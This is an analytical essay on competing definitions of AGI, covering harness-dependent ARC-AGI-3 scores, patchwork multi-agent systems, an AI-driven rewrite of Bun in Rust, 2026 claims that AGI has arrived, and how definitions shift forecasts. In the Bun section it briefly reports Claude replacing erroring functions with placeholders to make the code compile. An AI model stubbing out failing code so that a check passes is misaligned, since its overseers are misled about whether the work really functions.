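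Search tools can also hide a lack of memory. A model that looks up facts is less likely to invent them, but it may still be unable to recall reliably what it learned in training. It also lacks a lasting record of its own experience. A database can make up for unreliable recall fairly well, but it helps less with the missing experience. For example, an accountant who has worked with a client for a year knows many things about that client that nobody wrote down.

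Hendrycks and his co-authors accept some added parts. They suggest that a model could get real long-term memory from a module that keeps adjusting its internal settings as it gains experience. But their distinction is hard to apply consistently. They tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason at length in writing before some answers, and they counted that reasoning as part of the model, even though it also uses one strength, writing, to compensate for difficulty solving problems in a single step.

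People who take a more permissive view can reply that humans rely on tools too. Doctors who look up doses are still considered able to practice medicine. Humans also depend on institutions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of AI agents to corporations and research institutions, which can solve problems too broad for any one member. In the permissive view, an AGI doesn't have to be a single unit just because a human mind is, so a machine's memory could be in a different building from the model that uses it.

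One way to find out how much a tool contributes is to give it to someone else. A calculator makes almost everyone good at long multiplication, so a correct answer reveals little about the user's own skill. A legal database helps a lawyer a lot but a ten-year-old very little, so most of the skill must be the lawyer's.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes Astra writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves. When the record of the game gets too long, the Provider Adapter uses *compaction*, replacing the record with a shorter version so the model can continue. These features manage the model's memory, but they don't work out a game's rules for it.

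ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web notes that Astra did much better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping the rest of the record probably helped a lot too. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

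OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why forgetting hurts performance so much. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

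Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models, because the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings people use in practice. Either approach is reasonable if every model gets the same treatment. After Astra's launch, however, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage did this.

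For a comparison with people, the higher score seems fairer. The human players could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, and it would be strange to test someone's skill at a game by erasing those thoughts after every turn. The adapter doesn't seem to deserve most of the credit either, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features and still scored only 38.3%. (This is a rough comparison, since Sol played the public games and Astra's scores come from a private set.)

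But the 99.9% result doesn't show that Astra has long-term memory, since the adapter only helps it remember earlier parts of the same game. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably call compaction another contortion.

Other harnesses do more than manage memory. When Astra could also run its own code, ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with a published score of 30.16%. The developer is describing its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. If the claim is correct, the large gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the standard harness may mostly reflect how well each model copes with poor memory.

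### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a much looser system. In a *patchwork AGI*, general ability comes from many agents working together, none of which is an AGI on its own. The agents have different skills and tools, and they pass each task to the one best suited to it. If no single agent can do a task, they can split it up or work on it together.

Suppose someone asks for a financial report. Agent A divides the work and has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and Agent D writes code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce the report even though no single agent in it could.

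This example is a little weak, because many current models can search, read documents and run code without help. Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument is stronger. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also build harnesses for particular fields, which can make an agent better in that field but worse elsewhere. Both practices produce specialized agents, and shared communication standards let agents from different companies find and use each other.

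A patchwork AGI could develop without anyone planning it, either gradually as agents gain skills or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. They argue that such a system could arise, but they haven't produced one in an experiment. A general model could take over much of the specialists' work if it became cheap enough, although Tomašev and colleagues think specialists might still be slightly cheaper.

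A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognize because there may be no single system to test and no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive abilities. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups can complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

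The tester still has to decide what belongs to the group. If a group fails a task in Korean contract law, it could hire an agent that specializes in Korean contracts and try again. A group that can keep adding members will almost never fail, as long as someone sells the missing skill. The tester could prevent this by fixing the membership and budget in advance, or could allow hiring but require the group to identify the skill it lacks, find a suitable agent and check its work, as a human manager would.

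Some members of the group might be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical work and the agents set the goals and coordinated the work themselves. If humans did the directing, the idea would be trivial, because a group with a capable person in charge can already do a great deal.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

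In May 2026, Sumner used many AI agents to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows that divided up the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and merged the new version after 11 days. The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

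Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't an independent judge. But outsiders can confirm that the new code is in use. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

The agents had a fixed division of labor. One copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked. The agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before the program would compile, and then worked on the tests it failed.

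If Sumner's estimate is right, the agents did as much work as a small team does in a year. This doesn't make them a one-year, three-person AGI in Ngo's sense, which requires a system to beat any such team across most cognitive tasks. The work was also unusually easy to divide and check. Bun's old program already showed what the new one should do, its 1,448 Zig files were a convenient way to divide the work, and an existing test suite with more than a million checks showed the agents where they had gone wrong. By contrast, the ten specialists planning a tram line had to divide up a project that nobody fully understood yet.

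Sumner also made the main decisions. He chose the new language and decided to translate the whole program at once, keeping its structure. He spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude, then had the agents try the process on three files. For most of the 11 days he monitored their output and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong.

Things often went wrong. About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, some of them ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work in the same folder, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with placeholders. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

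Sumner acted as manager to a team of Claude agents. He set the goal and designed how the agents would coordinate, so the project doesn't meet even the weaker definition of a patchwork AGI. To test whether the agents could do a manager's work too, someone could give them a program with no tests and ask whether it needs rewriting.

### Would one agent have done as well?

A group of agents uses much more computing power than a single agent working for the same length of time. To find out whether the group adds anything beyond that extra computing power, a tester would have to give the single agent the same total budget. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days could use as much computing power as one copy working for 704 days, or nearly two years. If one copy could have translated Bun in that time, the group was faster but no more capable.

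A fair comparison would also need a good harness for the single agent. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how badly a model can do when it keeps losing its earlier reasoning. A group can avoid this problem by giving each agent a short job, so it might beat a single agent with poor memory but lose to the same agent with compaction. The comparison should also include the best of many independent attempts, since several tries can beat one even if the agents never communicate.

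Sumner wanted a working program, so he had no reason to run such a comparison. The newer runs of the Remote Labor Index don't settle the question either, because they added a critic, more time and more software at once.

Agents that check each other's work help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and each reviewer misses one in five. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about 40 bugs. If they always miss the same ones, they will both miss 200, and the second reviewer will find nothing new. Copies of one model are probably somewhere in between. Because they share the same training, they have the same gaps in knowledge and are often prone to the same wrong answers. But they don't always give the same answer, partly because of randomness and partly because they may have different instructions and information.

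Sumner used this second difference by showing the reviewers only the changes to the code, without the first agent's reasoning, and telling them to assume that the code was wrong. They caught many bugs, including one that would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice. A group of models from different companies might do even better, although those models also learn from much of the same text. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. In Sumner's project, though, copies with a shared goal still interfered with each other's files.

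The new version of Bun still had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now didn't), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked for an error and also did some necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the work never happened. Human reviewers might easily have missed this too. The compiler and the test suite don't share Claude's training data, but they didn't catch these mistakes either.

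## Which definitions do the strongest systems of 2026 meet?

The people who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived were mostly talking about a single model, not a team of agents like the one that translated Bun. Few of them defined AGI, and those who did used very different standards.

### The claims and the definitions behind them

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI had appeared around this time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

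OpenAI president Greg Brockman has discussed AGI without saying how to check for it. According to a report cited by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

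Besides the definition of AGI in its charter, OpenAI has a shorter one, which Information Age quotes as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to say so. He clearly had one, as he promised 400,000 more chips at the same time (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang didn't define AGI, and his incentive is a good reason to ask for a definition,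 though it doesn't make his claim false.

In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World describes his standard as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, so Huang was either repeating his earlier claim or using a new standard.

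Dean Ball's claim about Claude Opus 4.5 is easier to check, because he said the model at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra denied this in Planned Obsolescence but accepts that people have built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent". She tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down".

The investment firm Sequoia may have weakened the definition of AGI the most. Briggs quotes its version in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia admits that this is imprecise. The definition doesn't specify a range of tasks or a pass mark, so almost any capable program could qualify.

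The research company Forrester did better by publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra came out. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages. That stage requires competence only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would call narrow AI. Astra wrote its own tools while playing ARC-AGI-3, and it learned during a session but lost what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg" and says that Astra is barely over the threshold on two of the three criteria.

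### The academics' argument

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made a more careful case in early 2026, before OpenAI released Astra. In a comment in *Nature*, they asked "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" and answered yes. Their starting definition, included in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They want to judge machines the way people judge each other, by watching what they do and letting the evidence accumulate.

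Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes sorting this evidence into three levels. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test checks. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In their view, leading language models had already reached the first two levels, and it would be unfair to demand the third, which few humans reach.

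They also reject several other requirements. Stephen Hawking, they note, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. They argue that a system doesn't need its own goals, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. And they say that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. People who define AGI by learning won't accept the chess argument, because they would want to know how quickly each player could learn a new game.

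The philosopher Daniel Story complained on Daily Nous that Chen and his co-authors change their standard partway through the argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call the human standard biased when critics mention controlling a body. Their evidence is also narrower than their definition. Olympiad medals and PhD-level problems cover only a small part of "almost all cognitive tasks", which also include everyday ones such as remembering last week's meeting.

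In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that we must define intelligence before looking for it in a machine. In a passage that Briggs quotes, he argues that the evidence amounts to an appeal to the Turing test, which "cannot distinguish genuine intelligence from a mere clever simulation". The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point by imagining a look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible message. The table could hold any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

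A company that only wants its accounts done correctly can ignore this objection. But Maudlin adds that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is itself relevant evidence, and this matters even to people who care only about what a machine can do. Chen and his co-authors correctly say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide, but a tester needs more evidence from a model because abilities that go together in people may not go together in it.

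In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the *Nature* comment by describing an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with the people's final ratings. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Comparing only the final ratings would miss this difference, which could matter a lot in a newsroom or a clinic, for example.

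Their evidence predates Astra, which may handle uncertainty better. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and say that few firms report meaningful returns from it. Both are weak evidence about ability, because companies can be slow to adopt AI that works.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society checked Huang's and Brockman's claims against the public evidence. The Society noted that neither man had specified a definition or a test, so it used other people's. It relied on published results for Astra, without running new trials, and compared them with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, including the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

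The best evidence the Society found was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize is independent of OpenAI. Most of the other figures come from OpenAI, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. OpenAI also tested Astra on browsing, software engineering and professional work. The Society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its account of the evidence doesn't include Astra operating a robot in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree or being tried in an actual job.

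The comparison table begins with the Turing test and the *Lovelace test*, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Both have the entry "Prior GPT evidence" in the column for Astra's results. The Lovelace test is awkward to apply to language models because developers can rarely explain in detail why a model wrote a particular sentence, so a bad poem might pass as easily as a new theorem.

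The "prior GPT evidence" is accurately labelled, but it doesn't show how Astra would do. The Society warns against crediting Astra with another OpenAI model's Navier–Stokes proof, and the same caution should apply to older models' results. Even GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o got very different results in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. OpenAI also says it has made Astra better at "communicating transparently", which might make it worse at pretending to be a person.

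ARC Prize wouldn't call Astra an AGI either, even though the most impressive result came from its benchmark. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model his organization had tested. But ARC Prize wrote in its own report that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's small, closed games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to the ten tasks in his bet. According to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned summary and therefore a weak source, Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of them.

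### GPT-6 Astra, definition by definition

The table uses only results from GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot notes that this model trails Claude in some areas, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beats it in the humanoid simulation. But there are published results for the original Astra on a wider variety of tests, so it is the best choice for a comparison across definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Nearest measurement of GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
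|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Interrogators can't tell it from a person | None | Not tested |
| IKEA test | Assemble furniture using a robot | 80% at checking photographs of furniture for mistakes | Not tested |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | 46.1 points out of 100 controlling a simulated humanoid | Not tested |
| Nilsson's employment test | Be able to do people's jobs acceptably, including dishwasher | At most five dishes loaded in ten simulated attempts | Not met |
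| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on the long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, by OpenAI's own figures | Not met |
| Huang's March standard | Create an app worth a billion dollars | None | Not tested |
| Ng's Turing-AGI test | Learn and do several days of remote work as well as a professional | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | Not tested |
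| Google DeepMind's "competent" level | Match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | High scores in mathematics, but no agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Score above the human median on all ten | None | Not tested |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten domains | None, since the published 57% is GPT-5's | Not tested |
| Universal intelligence | Earn rewards across every computable environment | None, and there is no pass mark | Not tested |
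| ARC Prize's definition | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness | Not tested |
| Robot student test | Earn a university degree | None | Not tested |
| Einstein test | Find general relativity using only knowledge from before 1911 | None | Not tested |
| Ngo's 1-day AGI | Beat most experts at most tasks when they have a day for each | None with that time limit | Not tested |
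| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Do eight of ten difficult tasks | One or two, by Marcus's reported count | Not met |
| OpenAI's "organizations" level | Do the work of a whole organization | None | Not tested |
| The *Nature* comment | Reach the first two levels of evidence | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Met |
| Forrester's first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools under supervision | Forrester's own assessment | Met |

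Astra meets two of the 19 standards, fails three, and has not taken the test for the other 14. Neither pass is very strong evidence of AGI. The *Nature* comment's levels of evidence are loose enough that Astra's results in mathematics and science make a pass reasonable, but nobody has checked Astra on "almost all cognitive tasks", as the comment's starting definition would require. Forrester wrote the other standard and graded Astra on it.

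The failures also depend on judgment. The employment test and OpenAI's charter both include physical work, and a system that can hardly load a dishwasher in a simulation isn't ready for a dishwashing job. Even on the long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored only 59.3% by OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society lists, and 42.6% on version 1.1 of the exam. Someone who left out physical work and counted by wages might judge Astra more favorably, but would still have to explain those scores. The bet runs until the end of 2027, so a later model may still win it for Brundage.

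Astra may still meet a definition that nobody has tested it against. It might well reach Google DeepMind's "competent" level if somebody chose the tasks and recruited the skilled adults to compare it with. It would probably miss the 100% that *A Definition of AGI* requires, because it doesn't keep what it learns from one session to the next. ARC Prize's definition counts as untested because it covers any skill a human can acquire, and games test only a few of those skills.

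Some of these tests would be easy to run. Jones and Bergen needed a few hundred participants and five-minute chats, so a Turing test of Astra could be done in a few weeks. The coffee test would be harder, because it requires a capable robot and many people willing to let it into their homes. Astra can't take the Einstein test, because it already learned about relativity in training.

### Do they disagree about the machine or the word?

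Huang and Marcus may agree about more than their public argument suggests. Huang conceded in March that 100,000 AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia, and Marcus would probably accept that. They still disagree about AGI because Huang was willing to use the term for a system that could create one briefly successful app.

Forrester and ARC Prize also report the same two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, but Forrester calls Astra an AGI and ARC Prize doesn't. Testing Astra on more games wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because Forrester's definition requires only early signs of three abilities, while ARC Prize's requires the ability to learn anything a human can.

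Cotra and Ball disagree about what current systems can do and about how to read the definition of AGI. A tester can find out whether Claude Opus 4.5 can run a vending machine at a profit by having it run one. Whether a failure would rule it out as AGI depends on how much work counts as "most" and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have.

Other disagreements are mainly factual. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can test this by looking for examples. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that models with excellent benchmark scores get much worse when conditions change slightly. This is probably the most important factual dispute, because if they are right, Astra's high scores are weak evidence of how well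 it would do on tests it hasn't taken.

Feser's objection is different because no test result would answer it. Even if Astra met every definition in the table, he could say that it was simulating intelligence. He and an engineer could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether behavior can ever show intelligence.

### Are critics moving the goalposts?

Forrester accuses critics of "moving the goalposts of AGI out toward superintelligence". Its main example is Marcus, who helped to develop *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Marcus also accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester is right that some of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence than to ordinary human ability, but it gets the order of events wrong. Marcus and Brundage made their bet in December 2024, ten months before *A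 Definition of AGI* appeared. Both standards already existed when Marcus answered Huang, and he chose the stricter one. *A Definition of AGI* wouldn't have supported Huang either, because nobody has scored Astra on it.

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice and says its tests have to advance as AI does. But its definition of AGI is much broader than any of those tests, and it had already warned in March that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI.

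Researchers have sometimes abandoned a test of general intelligence after a machine passed it. After Deep Blue won at chess, hardly anyone still accepted the game as such a test. This was reasonable because Deep Blue couldn't do anything else, so its win showed that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence.

The same defense works for critics of the Turing test. ELIZA did about as well on it as GPT-4o, which is a serious flaw in the test whatever one thinks of GPT-4.5. Critics also knew about look-up tables and the simple chatbot Eugene Goostman years before a large language model passed, so they didn't have to invent an objection afterwards.

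Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that people who announce AGI have weakened the term. They argue that it originally meant flexible competence in many environments, and that some people later redefined it as good benchmark scores or economically useful work. Huang's billion-dollar app and Sequoia's "figure things out" definition support this argument. But the economic meaning isn't new, since Gubrud's 1997 definition and Nilsson's employment test were already about machines taking over people's work.

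Critics can't reasonably answer every success by saying the test was too weak, because they would then never have to accept any machine as an AGI. They can avoid this by saying beforehand what would change their minds, as Marcus did when he agreed that eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence. Walsh's standard is less useful, because a system with uneven abilities might always fail at something an eight-year-old finds trivial. Huang and Brockman have the opposite problem, since neither said what result would have convinced him that Astra was not an AGI.

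## How much does the choice of definition change the forecasts?

People who forecast AGI usually have to define it first, so that someone can later judge whose prediction was right. Forecasts collected between late 2024 and mid-2026 put the median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, anywhere from 2028 to 2098. Some of this range comes from the definitions, but much of it comes from who answered, when they answered and how the question was worded.

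### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, now about "weakly general AI", has its criteria in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder one is about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria for a prediction market. In both, one unified system has to meet every condition:

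| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| **Language and knowledge** | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a word like "it" refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject |
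| **Mathematics or programming** | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only one answer to each |
| **Learning or physical skill** | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
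| **Who could do all this** | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

The car model task is much like the IKEA test, except that one success is enough, apparently even after repeated failures. One success is also enough for the two-hour Turing test, if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

Either question can resolve without anyone running all these tests if a developer credibly states that its system meets the criteria. If people dispute this for the easier question, its author and two AI experts vote. The harder question can also resolve separately through a vote by a similar committee. The forecasts therefore depend partly on how strict forecasters expect the judges to be.

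In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The harder definition roughly triples the wait, from about two years to about six. This fits Cotra's warning in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can "double or triple" the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Both medians predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may have changed since.

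### Is the robot responsible for the four years?

The model car requirement is the most obvious reason for the later date, since language models have improved much faster at answering questions than robots have at assembling furniture. But every row of the table differs, so the gap between the two dates doesn't measure the effect of requiring a robot.

A separate forecast gives a little evidence about which requirement forecasters expected to take longest. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029. Two months earlier, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which also includes a Turing test, had a median of July 2032. If the two Turing tests are about equally hard, forecasters expected another requirement, probably the robot task, to take about three years longer.

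Even then, the robot wouldn't account for all three years, because requiring several successes delays the date by itself. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2030 and the same chance of building the car by then. If the two are unrelated, the chance that it can do both by 2030 is only 25%, so the median date for doing both is later than 2030, even though the median for each task is 2030. The same advances would probably help with both tasks, so the delay would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear unless the two abilities always arrived together.

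The easier question has a different problem, which is that its median forecast moved later even though AI was improving rapidly. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027. Over the next eleven months, that median moved 16 months later, while the median for the harder question moved by only about three months.

One possible explanation is that the easier question includes requirements that have little to do with ability. A model that can solve research-level mathematics problems should find the SAT easy, but the question also requires that its training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes many more than that. A model could therefore be good enough at mathematics and still break the rule, unless the judges overlooked it. Someone also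 has to test whether the same system can learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, and AI companies may not care enough about a 1984 video game to run that test.

Forecasters also disagree a great deal about each question. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system ran from November 2027 to December 2041. This 14-year range is far wider than the gap between the two medians. Manifold uses the same criteria, but its market has given an expected date of about 2036. An expected date is an average, so a small chance that AGI takes until 2080 makes it later without necessarily changing the median. Changing the group of forecasters and the type of average can shift the date by about as much as changing the definition.

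### The top tenth of every profession

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, uses a much stricter definition. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI must be a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as paying a person.

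The word "every" makes this definition very demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, doctors and programmers would not be an AGI if it ran a hotel only as well as the 85th-percentile hotel manager. The cost limit could also matter. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost more than 25 times as much per game as a successful human player.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, when they expected this. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

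These dates come with a condition that headlines can easily lose. Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. If there is an 80% chance that it happens at all, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, if one draws a straight line between the experts' dates. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

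The condition also makes this partly a forecast of opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other panelists will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. The panelists may also have had different machines in mind. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That requires higher performance than beating the 90th percentile, but on a less demanding range of tasks than 90% of those in every occupation.

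In the same survey, the panel also forecast a much narrower milestone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The median expert expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. So the experts expected about 20 years to pass between reliable completion of eight-hour software tasks and top-tenth performance in every office job. Because the same panel made both forecasts, differences between groups can't explain this gap.

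The surveyed experts' short-term forecasts may already have been too slow. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2050 forecast, but it doesn't mean the forecast is wrong, since software tasks are a small part of professional work.

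### Every task or every occupation?

The largest gap between two published dates comes from two questions in one survey that seem to mean almost the same thing. The research group AI Impacts regularly asks AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

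According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the fourth round of the survey was published in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, 56 years later.

The later date for occupations is hard to make sense of, because machines that can do every task better than people can also do all the tasks in a surgeon's job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that researchers may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, even when AI is better at everything. But the definition requires only that machines *could* do the work, even if people would prefer a human. 80,000 Hours' other explanation is that the researchers didn't think very carefully about the questions.

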